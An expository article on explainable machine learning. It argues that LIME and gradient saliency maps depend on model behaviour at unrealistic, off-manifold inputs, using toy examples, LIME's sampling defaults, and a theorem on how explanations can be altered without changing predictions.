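# How inputs unlike real data undermine LIME and gradient saliency explanations

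## What a saliency explanation claims, and the argument against it

A saliency explanation gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to one prediction by a machine-learning classifier. The scores together are called an attribution, or a saliency map when drawn as an image. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so the doctor can judge whether the reasons are sensible. This check matters because a classifier can rely on a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) give the example of a "healthy" prediction that may be based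 on clinical facts or on a coincidence in the dataset.

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the scores. Two early and influential ones are the gradient map, which computes them from the classifier's derivative, and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around one input. Both depend on what the classifier does with inputs other than the one being explained, and most of those inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Critics argue that this undermines the explanations.

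### Logits and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of d numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or blood values, and returns a raw score, or logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The class with the highest logit also gets the highest probability.

The input gradient is the list of d slopes of one logit, one slope for each input number. Each slope tells how fast the logit rises as that number rises and the others stay put. (Training uses a different gradient, with respect to the network's weights.)

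Take a camera with three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a classifier that sorts its pictures into day and night. Let the day logit be

S = 2x₁ + 3x₂² − x₃

and let the picture be (0.6, 0.5, 0.5). Then S = 1.2 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 1.45. If the night logit is 0.45, softmax gives day a probability of about 0.73. The input gradient of S is (2, 6x₂, −1), which at this picture comes to (2, 3, −1). Brightening the second pixel by 0.01 should therefore raise the logit by about 0.03, and the exact figure is 0.0303. The second pixel gets the largest score, and the third counts against day.

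In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed reading a gradient's sign as showing whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the prediction, and its size as showing how strongly. They used the gradient of the class probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who made saliency maps for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient of the logit, as does most later work. Their reason, given for a companion technique in the same paper, is that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. To make the map, they drop the signs and, in colour images, keep the largest of each pixel's three slopes.

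### Two methods and one question

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, where the logit is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of a weight is a natural measure of its pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. They also interpret the saliency map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most.

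LIME also produces a linear model, but fits it to the classifier's outputs on many copies of the input, each with some words deleted or some patches greyed out. This model, called a surrogate, is a weighted sum that approximates those outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues promise local fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". In LIME, this fidelity is agreement between the surrogate and the classifier on the altered copies. It is distinct from faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the classifier actually uses.

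LIME and gradient saliency both try to answer a counterfactual question about what the model would have output if a feature had been different. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, find the same question behind saliency methods generally. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, ask which parts of the image would most change the classifier's decision if it had not seen them. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the claim that a feature was "important" to a prediction can only be understood as a counterfactual.

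For a gradient, a "different" feature is slightly brighter or darker, whereas for LIME it has been removed. In the three-pixel example, turning the second pixel black lowers the day logit by 0.75, while extrapolating the slope of 3 to black would predict a fall of 1.5. Neither number is wrong. Removing a feature also means choosing a value to replace it, because the classifier needs a number in every slot. Shapley values, which share out credit by averaging over combinations of present and absent features, require the same choice. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the meaning of a feature's absence among five choices that can be hidden in an attribution, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions.

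### The data manifold

*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes data in general as points on a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The sheet has two dimensions, but the curve has one, because a single number, the distance along the curve, is enough to locate any data point. The curve covers none of the sheet's area. For photographs, the sheet corresponds to the space of all possible pixel arrays, and the curve corresponds to a thin surface, called the data manifold, on or near which the photographs lie.

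The picture is plausible because filling pixel arrays with random values would, in practice, never produce a natural image, whereas slightly stretching or brightening a photograph gives another photograph. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes most points in the space as meaningless noise. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated that the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, vary along only 26 to 43 dimensions, although each consists of 150,528 numbers. They also call the manifold hypothesis for images controversial, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list looser versions of it, in which the dimension varies from place to place or the data merely cluster around a surface. The argument against saliency explanations is compatible with these looser versions,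 because it needs only that real data hardly vary in most directions.

At any point on the curve, a pencil can move along it or away from it. A small step in a tangent direction stays on the manifold to first order, meaning that the distance between its endpoint and the manifold shrinks faster than the step does. A normal direction is at right angles to every tangent direction. For photographs, according to Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, a small tangent step changes something that can vary while the image stays natural, and a normal step leads out of the natural images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use a projection matrix P to split a gradient g into a tangent part, Pg, and a normal part, g − Pg.

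Suppose the second and third pixels of the toy camera point at the same patch of sky, so they have equal values in every real picture. Real pictures then fill the plane x₂ = x₃. Brightening both pixels equally is a step tangent to this plane, while brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount is a step normal to it. The gradient (2, 3, −1) splits into a tangent part (2, 1, 1) and a normal part (0, 2, −2).

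People often confuse inputs that are off the manifold with inputs that are rare or impossible. A sharp photograph of a camel in snow is rare, but it lies on the manifold, in a region with little data. The pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is off the manifold, even if both show ordinary scenes. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) uses this average to show that the manifold must curve. A medical record that gives a patient's age as four and lists thirty years of smoking is impossible, since nothing in the world could produce it. Off-manifold inputs need not be impossible, because anyone can average two photographs, or paste a grey square onto one, and give the result to a classifier. Being off the manifold is also a matter of degree, since on a strict reading a little sensor noise is enough. Many papers instead refer to out-of-distribution inputs, by which Hase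 and colleagues mean inputs that do not come from the training distribution.

### The argument in steps

Wäldchen and colleagues make the argument in a few dense paragraphs, and others had made parts of it earlier. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The explanation depends on the model's behaviour at altered inputs.
2. Most of these altered inputs are off the data manifold.
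3. Training hardly constrains the model's behaviour there.
4. So something other than the model's treatment of real data fixes part of the explanation.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. LIME runs the classifier on altered inputs. A gradient computation runs it only on the original input, but the gradient is a limit of differences between the output there and the outputs at nearby points. Two functions that agree at a single point can have entirely different gradients there. To reject the premise, a defender would need an explanation that compares outputs on real inputs only, or one that finds importance in the network's internal computation without any comparison. Avoiding comparison altogether is difficult. Several methods that pass relevance scores backwards through a network compare the inputs of every layer with baseline values, so Wäldchen and colleagues count them as using a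 counterfactual at each layer.

For LIME, premise 2 is easy to believe, because a photograph with patches greyed out is unlike any real photograph. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) attributes the problem to the heuristic way LIME chooses its changes. For gradients, the argument depends on the number of tangent and normal directions. If the estimate by Pope and colleagues is roughly right, an ImageNet photograph has at most a few dozen tangent directions and more than 150,000 normal ones. Wäldchen and colleagues go further and suggest that gradient methods are "arguably" always off-manifold for highly non-linear classifiers unless training takes account of the gradient itself. That seems too strong, because the tangent part of a gradient does describe how the output changes along real variation. One way to answer premise 2 is to make the alterations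 realistic. Chang and colleagues fill the removed region with plausible content from a generative model instead of blur or random colour, and one could likewise keep only the tangent part of a gradient. Realistic alterations are easier to make in some domains. In Connect Four, for example, a random arrangement of pieces can be a valid position if the two players' counts balance.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) state in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that training determines the classifier only in directions along the manifold. More data of the same kind would not help, because there is no right answer to learn off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues make this point with the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how the data arise. When classes are equally common, its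 probability for a class is the density of that class at x divided by the sum of the densities of all classes at x. Away from the manifold, all of these densities are zero or undefined, so the ratio is undefined.

A real network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure determine what it outputs there. Wäldchen and colleagues grant that gradients often carry useful information, which they credit to training by gradient descent, but they add that later changes to the model can quickly destroy it. Premise 3 would fail for a model trained on the altered inputs as well, which is the remedy that both they and Hase and colleagues propose. It would also matter little for a model with off-manifold robustness, whose output changes much less under normal steps than under tangent ones. The normal part of such a model's gradient is small, so the data leave little of the gradient undetermined.

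The toy camera illustrates the argument if we add the term 10(x₃ − x₂) to the day logit. The term is zero for every real picture, so no test on real pictures can distinguish the new classifier from the old one. But the gradient changes from (2, 3, −1) to (2, −7, 9), and the third pixel, which counted mildly against day, becomes the strongest evidence for it. Only the tangent part, (2, 1, 1), stays the same. The effect of removing a pixel also changes. Turning the third pixel black raises the old logit by 0.5 but lowers the new one by 4.5.

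This matters even when nobody has tampered with the model. Hase and colleagues imagine training BERT, a language model, to label single words as positive or negative, and then explaining each label by replacing the word with the model's placeholder symbol. Each explanation compares the word's score with the placeholder's score. No labelled example determined the placeholder's score, which depended largely on the designer's choices and the random seed.

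They also give a good counterargument. For a single trained model, confidence unambiguously fell because someone replaced the features. On that view, the explanation accurately describes the function the model computes, including any accidents of training. They respond that people who read that a feature was important expect to learn how the model came to treat it as evidence, and do not expect the answer to depend on a random seed. The dispute is therefore partly about what the reader wants to know. An engineer worried about dirt on a camera lens has good reason to ask what the classifier does with blotted images, but someone who wants to know which symptoms led to a diagnosis is asking a different question.

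Gradients face a separate objection even when every step stays on the manifold, because a Taylor expansion may be accurate only very close to the image. The slope for the toy camera's second pixel is 3 at half brightness and 0 at black, and Samek and colleagues warn that in a deep network the gradient can change much more quickly than the prediction does. LIME covers a wider region but has a similar problem. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a model that is highly non-linear even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation. The two objections are independent. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, yet the data can still leave the part of that gradient normal to the manifold undetermined. A sharply curved classifier can have a gradient that is right about real variation, but only for a tiny change in brightness. A defender could answer the second objection by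 showing that the linear approximation holds over changes as large as people have in mind when they ask whether a pixel mattered. The alternative is to average gradients over a wider range, as integrated gradients does along a path from a baseline to the input, and explain what the average means.

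## How LIME builds inputs unlike real data

Whether most of LIME's altered inputs are off the data manifold, as premise 2 of the argument states, depends on how LIME alters them.

### The algorithm

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the procedure for images, which runs as follows with the LIME software's default settings.

1. Split the image into segments, also called superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The segments are the interpretable features, the units that will get scores.
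2. Make 1,000 samples, which are altered copies of the image. For each one, flip a fair coin for every segment to decide whether it stays on or goes off, and record the results as a list z of ones and zeros.
3. Fill each segment that is off with its own average colour, or with one fixed colour such as black if the user prefers.
4. Run the classifier on every sample and record its probability y for the class in question.
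5. Give each sample a proximity weight π, which is larger the more segments are still on.
6. Fit the surrogate, a weighted linear model that predicts y from z. Its coefficients are the attribution.

The last step finds the numbers β₀, β₁, …, β_d that minimise

Σ π (y − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − β_d z_d)² + λ(β₁² + … + β_d²)

where d is the number of segments and the sum runs over all the samples. The first bracket is the surrogate's error on one sample. The term with λ, which is 1 by default, is a ridge penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Users typically look at the five segments with the largest positive coefficients.

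This is a special case of the objective that Ribeiro and colleagues minimise, L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly the surrogate g imitates the classifier f near the input, and Ω measures how complex g is. In their experiments, Ω limits g to at most K words or segments, and the algorithm picks those K features before fitting their coefficients.

For text, the features are the distinct words of the document, and turning a feature off deletes that word. LIME therefore needs no replacement value, but the remaining words rarely form a sentence.

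Tables are harder because an age or an income has no "off" state. The software makes 5,000 samples by default. For each numerical column, it draws a new value from a normal distribution with the column's spread in the training data, centred by default on the column's mean rather than on the value in the record being explained. It draws categories, such as occupations, at their training frequencies. The entry in z is 1 if the new number falls in the same quarter of the training values as the original, or if the new category is the same. A coefficient for age therefore compares people in the applicant's age band with everyone else. The software draws each column separately, so it can combine an age of four with thirty years of smoking.

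### How far the samples lie from the original

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2022), the manual for the R version of LIME, lists the defaults for images as 50 segments, a removal probability of one half and a grey fill. With these settings, a sample loses 25 segments on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and about 97 percent of samples lose between 18 and 32.

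A sample with five or fewer of its 50 segments off would still look much like the photograph. Of the 2⁵⁰ equally likely on-off patterns, 2,369,936 have five or fewer segments off, or about 2 in a billion. At 1,000 samples per run, about two runs in a million would contain such a sample.

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured the distance in pixel values instead. For ImageNet photographs, they found that the Euclidean distance between a sample and the original is about 0.7 times the Euclidean length of the original's pixel array. Blacking out each segment on a coin flip would give nearly the same ratio, because it erases half of the squared length on average, and the square root of one half is about 0.71.

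LIME as a method does not require such distant samples. In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues first pick at random how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then pick at random which ones. Under that rule, about 12 percent of the samples of a 50-segment image would lose five segments or fewer.

LIME's version for tables also samples far from the row being explained. If a column's values are roughly bell-shaped, a new value lands in the same quartile as the original about one time in four. In a table with twelve such columns, the average sample matches the original's quartile in three of them, and the chance of matching in ten or more is about 4 in 100,000. Most runs of 5,000 samples would contain no sample that matches in ten or more columns.

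However, an input can be far from the original and still lie on the data manifold. A row that differs from an applicant's record in nine columns may be an ordinary record of someone else. But ordinary photographs don't have half of their patches flattened to single colours. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, compared LIME's samples with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much an image classifier's internal activations differ between two sets of images. The distance was 30.5 for LIME's default samples and 6.7 when a generative model filled the gaps with plausible content.

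### What the coefficients converge to

Because the samples are random, so are the coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. When the proximity weights are nearly equal, the limit for segment j is simple:

βⱼ = (average output with segment j on) − (average output with segment j off)

Both averages cover images in which every other segment is randomly on or off. The score is therefore the segment's average effect in images missing about half of their other segments. This can differ greatly from the effect of removing only that segment from the intact photograph.

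One of their examples is a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise, with missing segments filled with black. If the shape crosses five segments, removing any one of them from the original changes the output from 1 to 0. But when a given segment is on, the average output is only 1/16, because the other four must also be on. When it is off, the output is always 0. LIME therefore gives each segment a score of about 1/16. If the shape crosses ten segments, the score drops to 1/512, and only about one sample in 1,000 contains the whole shape.

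Garreau and Mardaoui count this example in LIME's favour, with some reason, because the segments that contain the shape get equal positive scores and all others get zero. They proved two other reassuring results. If a model is a sum of simpler models, its explanation is the sum of theirs. For a linear model with a black fill, a segment's score is the sum of its pixel values, each multiplied by its coefficient. In their experiments with smooth models, LIME's scores resembled integrated gradients summed over each segment. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) contains a similar formula for text and also finds that the explanations make sense for linear models and simple decision trees.

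The limit formula also shows that if the fill resembles the segment it replaces, the segment's score is close to zero however much the classifier relies on it, because switching it off changes little. Lindl and colleagues give an example in which the classifier recognises a band-aid. They tried eight rules for choosing the fill, including black, the segment's average colour and the average colour of its neighbours. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important segment under any of them.

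For tables, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the limit of LIME's coefficients when the model is linear. Each coefficient is the model's slope for that column times a factor. The factor amounts to the column's average value among samples in the same quarter as the original, minus its average among the remaining samples, with both averages weighted by proximity. A column that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so it correctly gets a score of zero.

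The factor can distort LIME's scores. In one test, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other columns. The two slopes are equally steep, but LIME scored them at about 11.4 and −4.1. When Garreau and von Luxburg narrowed the proximity weighting from a width of 1 to 0.53, the second score vanished, although the model had not changed. At that width, the weighted average of x₂ falls in the middle of the original record's quarter, so values inside the quarter have the same average as values outside it. They also proved that the surrogate's error at the original record generally does not shrink to zero, even for a linear model with unlimited samples.

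A follow-up paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), covers the software's default settings and more kinds of model. It confirms LIME's good behaviour on linear models but finds misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into boxes, as decision trees do.

These theorems show why taking more samples helps only partly. More samples bring the coefficients closer to their limit, but that limit is an average over the same altered inputs.

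### What the proximity weights can and cannot repair

The usual defence is that distant samples hardly count, because LIME gives them low weights. With the default settings for images, the weight is

π = exp(−D² / (2 × 0.25²)), where D = 1 − √(share of segments still on)

A sample's weight is about 0.98 with 5 of 50 segments off and still about 0.50 with 25 off. For 97 percent of samples, it is between 0.28 and 0.73. The software includes the unaltered photograph as the first sample, with a weight of 1. Since the other 999 weights average about 0.5, the original contributes only about 0.2 percent of the total weight.

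A narrower width would favour nearby samples more strongly, but LIME draws almost none. Tan and colleagues studied this problem using a different weight formula, exp(−s/σ²), where s is the number of segments switched off and σ is the width. At σ = 0.25, a sample with one segment off has a weight of about one ten-millionth. With 10 of 20 segments off, the weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so the ranking depends on which samples the random seed produced. Even with over 2,000 samples, the sets of top 20 segments from two seeds overlapped by only about 0.4, where 1 means identical sets.

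That result does not apply directly to the released software, whose default weights are much flatter. These are closer to the weights Tan and colleagues get at σ = 5, where most samples of a 40-segment image have weights around 0.45 and the weighting makes little difference to stability. Flat weights give stable scores, but the scores describe a wide region. Making the weights steeper narrows the region but leaves almost no data to fit. According to the documentation of ELI5, another implementation of LIME, neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations.

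A better solution is to draw samples near the photograph to begin with. Tan and colleagues propose a version that builds the weights into the coin flips, so that each segment stays on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). It has the same limit as LIME with their weights, and they report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples. At σ = 0.25, however, their formula switches a segment off only about once in nine million flips. Nearly every sample would be the unaltered photograph, so agreement between seeds at that setting is weak evidence of a good explanation. Their other version adds a little random noise to the input and is closely related to SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies. It fits the classifier better near the photograph and needs no replacement colour.

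Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, argue that a surrogate fitted close to the input can miss the classifier's decision boundary when that boundary is far away. They instead fit the surrogate to pairs of points just on either side of the boundary. In tests on six datasets with three kinds of neural network, their method had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations. But it finds those points by searching for small changes that flip the prediction, without checking that the points resemble real records.

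Garreau and Mardaoui note that LIME's default proximity weight for an image depends only on how many segments are off. Flattening ten patches of clear sky therefore gives a sample the same weight as flattening ten patches of a face, even though the first hardly alters the photograph and the second ruins it. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) instead multiply the classifier's output by a realism score. The score is 1 for the original image and 0 for one with every pixel hidden, and an anomaly detector places the other samples in between.

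The toy camera from the previous section shows that weighting inputs by proximity does not make up for their being unrealistic. With a black fill and no ridge penalty, LIME fits the day logit on the eight on-off patterns of three pixels, and the surrogate 1.2z₁ + 0.75z₂ − 0.5z₃ matches it exactly on all eight. Adding the term 10(x₃ − x₂) to the logit, which is zero for every real picture, changes the coefficients to 1.2, −4.25 and 4.5, and the fit is still exact. The two classifiers agree on the four patterns that keep the second and third pixels equal, so the whole change comes from the other four. No choice of positive proximity weights would alter either set of coefficients, because both surrogates already fit every pattern exactly.

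### Unrealistic samples, poor fidelity and unstable coefficients

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, ran three experiments that help to separate these problems in tables.

Burger tested when independent sampling produces points unlike the real data. The test took pairs of measurements from a breast-cancer dataset and added random noise to real cases, either separately for each measurement or with the correlation between the two preserved. A sample counted as low-density if it was farther from its nearest real cases than 90 percent of a separate set of real cases were. For the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei, which have a correlation of about 0.998, independent noise produced 66.4 percent low-density samples and correlated noise produced 11.7 percent. Real cases of such strongly related measurements lie close to a line, and most independent changes move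 a sample away from it. Radius and texture have a correlation of only 0.31, and the figures for them were 7.5 and 7.3 percent, so sampling measurements independently does little harm when they are weakly related.

Noise that preserves correlations can still produce impossible records. Burger repeated the test on five numerical columns of the Adult dataset, drawn from the US census, and counted samples with physically impossible values. Both kinds of noise produced such values in about 73 percent of samples, mostly by making capital gains or losses negative. Most people in the data have neither, and symmetric noise around two zeros makes at least one of them negative three times out of four. The rate depends heavily on which columns the table contains. On six columns from the same dataset that included age and working hours but not capital gains or losses, LIME's own sampler produced impossible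 values in only 0.2 percent of samples.

Burger tested fidelity on an artificial problem with two input features, using 50 inputs at which a small neural network was almost undecided between two classes. Around each input, Burger drew samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, fitted a logistic surrogate to the network's decisions, and compared the two models on fresh samples. Only 4.3 percent of the fresh samples fell within 0.3 of the input. For those, the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.109, compared with 0.054 over all fresh samples. A surrogate can therefore score well overall but fit poorly near the input it is meant to explain. The surrogates in this test were not LIME's and did not use proximity weights, which are meant to counter this problem. All 50 inputs also lay at the decision boundary, where the network is hardest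 to approximate with a simple surrogate. But nearby samples become even rarer with more features. With ten, the same distribution would put only about 1.5 samples in a billion within 0.3 of the input.

The last experiment used LIME's fitting procedure, without the division into quarters, to explain 250 predictions by a random forest on the six Adult columns. For the reference explanation, Burger replaced LIME's samples with real records drawn from the 150 training records nearest to the input. The other explanations used a second draw from the same records, the reference sample with its columns shuffled independently, and LIME's sampler. Burger compared each surrogate with the forest on the 50 nearest real records that had not been used to fit either model.

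| Samples used for the fit | Top feature differs from reference | Squared disagreement with the forest | Samples flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records (reference) | – | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Real records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 | 35.9% |

The detector behind the last column flagged 10.1 percent of held-out real records as unusual, and it flagged LIME's samples more than three times as often. The surrogate fitted to those samples differed from the forest nearly three times as much as the reference did, and its top feature was different in nine cases out of ten.

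Burger cautions against blaming the changed explanations on the unrealistic samples. LIME's sampler also covers a much wider region than the 150 nearest records, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of scale and realism. The 90 percent figure measures how often the explanations differ, not which of them is right. The 250 cases come from ten random splits of the same dataset.

Shuffling breaks the links between features, but in such a small neighbourhood it made few additional samples look unusual and barely affected fidelity. The top feature still changed in 20.4 percent of cases, compared with 8.0 percent from a fresh draw alone. Two surrogates can therefore imitate a model about equally well but rank its features differently, even when almost all of their samples look realistic.

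Unrealistic samples, poor fidelity and unstable coefficients are therefore separate faults, and fixing one may not fix the others. In the toy camera, fidelity is perfect and the coefficients never vary between runs, but half of the samples are unlike any real picture. Adding faint noise to a photograph produces samples close to the original, and a surrogate fitted to them can be stable and fit well, but the noise still points almost entirely away from the data manifold. Of the three faults, only unrealistic samples bear on premise 2. A dishonest developer can also exploit them by building a model that distinguishes LIME's samples from real records and behaves differently on each.

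## Why data leave most of the gradient undetermined

If two classifiers give the same output for every real input, their gradients at those inputs must agree in directions tangent to the data but can differ by any amount in directions normal to it. This is premise 3 applied to gradients, and it can be proved.

Along any path of real inputs, such as a photograph slowly growing brighter, the chain rule makes the output's rate of change equal to the dot product of the gradient and the path's direction. If two classifiers agree on all real inputs, their gradients therefore have the same dot product with every tangent direction, so the tangent parts of their gradients are equal. The normal parts can differ because no path of real inputs starts in a normal direction.

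### Income and tax

The smallest case has two inputs. Anders and colleagues imagine a bank that records each loan applicant's income and tax, where Anders and colleagues assume that tax is always 0.4 times income. All real records then lie on a line with direction (1, 0.4). Three linear scores give the same result on every one of them, namely 0.1 times income:

| Weights on income and tax | Score for income 50, tax 20 | Tangent part | Normal part |
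|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 5 | (0.086, 0.034) | (0.014, −0.034) |
| (0.5, −1) | 5 | (0.086, 0.034) | (0.414, −1.034) |
| (−0.3, 1) | 5 | (0.086, 0.034) | (−0.386, 0.966) |

The weights of a linear score are its gradient. As explanations, the three gradients contradict one another. Tax is irrelevant in the top row, counts heavily against the applicant in the middle row, and counts heavily in the applicant's favour in the bottom row. There are infinitely many such gradients, because the weights (0.1 + 0.4k, −k) give the same scores on real records for any number k.

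To find the tangent part of a gradient g, project it onto the data line. With v = (1, 0.4), the projection is

Pg = (g · v / v · v) v

The dot product g · v is 0.1 for all three gradients, and v · v is 1.16, so each projection is 0.1/1.16 times (1, 0.4), or about (0.086, 0.034).

This shared vector describes how the score changes along the line. One more unit of income, together with the 0.4 units of tax that come with it, adds 0.1 to the score. But the vector doesn't show which column the classifier uses, since its tax entry is 0.034 even for the classifier that ignores tax. How the vector is split between the columns also depends on their units. If the bank recorded tax in units one tenth the size, the line would have direction (1, 4) and the tangent part would be about (0.006, 0.024), so tax would have a larger entry than income. The score would still rise by 0.1 per unit of income along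 the line.

In the original example, the bank discriminates by giving gender, coded as 1 or −1, a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score changes no decision, but the weights on gender, income and tax become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. Gender's share of the total weight, ignoring signs, falls from 90 percent to about 0.06 percent. The gender weight itself has to stay at 0.9 to keep the same score gap between men and women with equal incomes.

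*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) applies the same construction to forecasting. Each series has two values, and the later is a fixed multiple of the earlier. Two models make identical forecasts for all such series, but the earlier value gets a gradient score of 0.00 for one model and 0.25 for the other. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also give the two models different scores. According to the preprint, the earlier value should score zero for both models because it adds no information once the later value is known. But the later value also adds nothing once the earlier one is known, so the rule, applied strictly, would give both values zero.

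### The extension theorem

Anders and colleagues proved a theorem that covers curved data manifolds and non-linear functions. The manifold must be smooth and properly embedded, which roughly means that it does not cross itself and has no missing edge points. Suppose f is any smooth function on the manifold, and v is any choice of normal vector at each point that varies smoothly across the manifold. Then some smooth function F on the whole input space equals f everywhere on the manifold, and the normal part of F's gradient there is v.

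The proof builds F in small patches.

1. Near any point of the manifold, choose coordinates that flatten it. The first d coordinates, u, give the position along the manifold. The other D − d coordinates, w, measure displacement away from it, and they are all zero on the manifold.
2. Inside the patch, set F(u, w) = f(u) + v₁(u)w₁ + v₂(u)w₂ + …, where the v's are the chosen normal slopes. On the manifold every w is zero, so F equals f. The slope of F in the direction of w₁ is v₁, and likewise for the others.
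3. Cover the whole manifold with overlapping patches and blend their functions, using smooth weights that add up to 1. Each weight is zero outside its own patch. Mathematicians call such a set of weights a partition of unity.
4. Check that blending has spoiled nothing. On the manifold, all the patch functions equal f, so their weighted average does too. The changing weights contribute an extra slope of f times the slope of their sum, but that sum is constantly 1, so the extra slope is zero.

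In the bank example, w corresponds to 0.4 × income − tax, which is zero on every real record, so its multiplier can be any number. Anders and colleagues suspect that the theorem is obvious to differential geometers, who would rarely need it.

They then derive a corollary about explanations. For any classifier and any target attribution, such as a picture of the number 42, there is another function that agrees with the classifier at every point of the data manifold, but whose gradient at each of those points matches the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D. The two functions therefore have the same training and test error.

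The derivation uses axes of which the first d are tangent to the manifold, and a new function whose gradient has the same D − d normal components as the target. Only the d tangent components can differ from the target. They stay as they were, because the function's values on the data fix them. If every component of the gradient and of the target lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each tangent component contributes a squared error of at most 1, so the mean squared error over all D components is at most d/D. Anders and colleagues prove the same bound for the gradient multiplied by the input and for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes scores backwards through the network.

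The bound depends on the limit of ±0.5. Anders and colleagues call this limit a convention, since rescaling an attribution does not change the relative importance of the inputs. But the limit applies to components along the tangent and normal axes, and limiting each pixel's score to ±0.5 is not enough to guarantee the bound.

Suppose all the data are plain grey images of 784 pixels that differ only in brightness, so d is 1. Let the gradient be 0.5 and the target −0.5 at every pixel. Their difference lies entirely along the one tangent direction, so no function that agrees with the classifier on the grey images can reduce it. The mean squared error is 1, far above 1/784. The gradient's component along the tangent direction is 14, so it has to shrink by a factor of 28 to satisfy the limit. The error then shrinks to exactly 1/784, as expected, but the explanation still has the wrong sign at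 every pixel.

An error therefore has to be compared with the size of the target. In general, the remaining error is the squared length of the tangent part of (gradient − target), divided by D. A manipulator can make the classifier's own tangent part negligible by making the normal part huge, as the bank did with its factor of 1,000, but cannot match the target's tangent part. For a target drawn at random, that part averages d/D of the squared length. So d/D is a good guide to how closely a typical target can be matched, but it does not guarantee a close match for a target chosen to lie along the manifold.

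### How small the ratio is

The estimate by Pope and colleagues gives a ratio d/D of 0.0002 to 0.0003 for ImageNet photographs. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, which give a ratio of 0.009 to 0.017.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight methods on images of the digit 1. Seven gave values from about 8 to 15, and the other gave 85. The survey also used photographs of a sculpted face that differ only in two camera angles and the lighting, so their true dimension should be 3. The method that gave 85 for the digits gave 26 for the photographs, while the others gave 3.5 to 10, so the 85 is probably too high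 as well. Even if 85 were right, about nine in ten directions would still be normal to the data manifold.

### Data near a manifold, or on none

Real data may lie near a manifold rather than on it. *Local Averaging Accurately Distills Manifold Structure From Noisy Data* (2025) models data as points on a manifold plus random noise in every direction. Such data spread into all D dimensions, so in principle a classifier's values on them determine the entire gradient, though they determine the part normal to the manifold only loosely.

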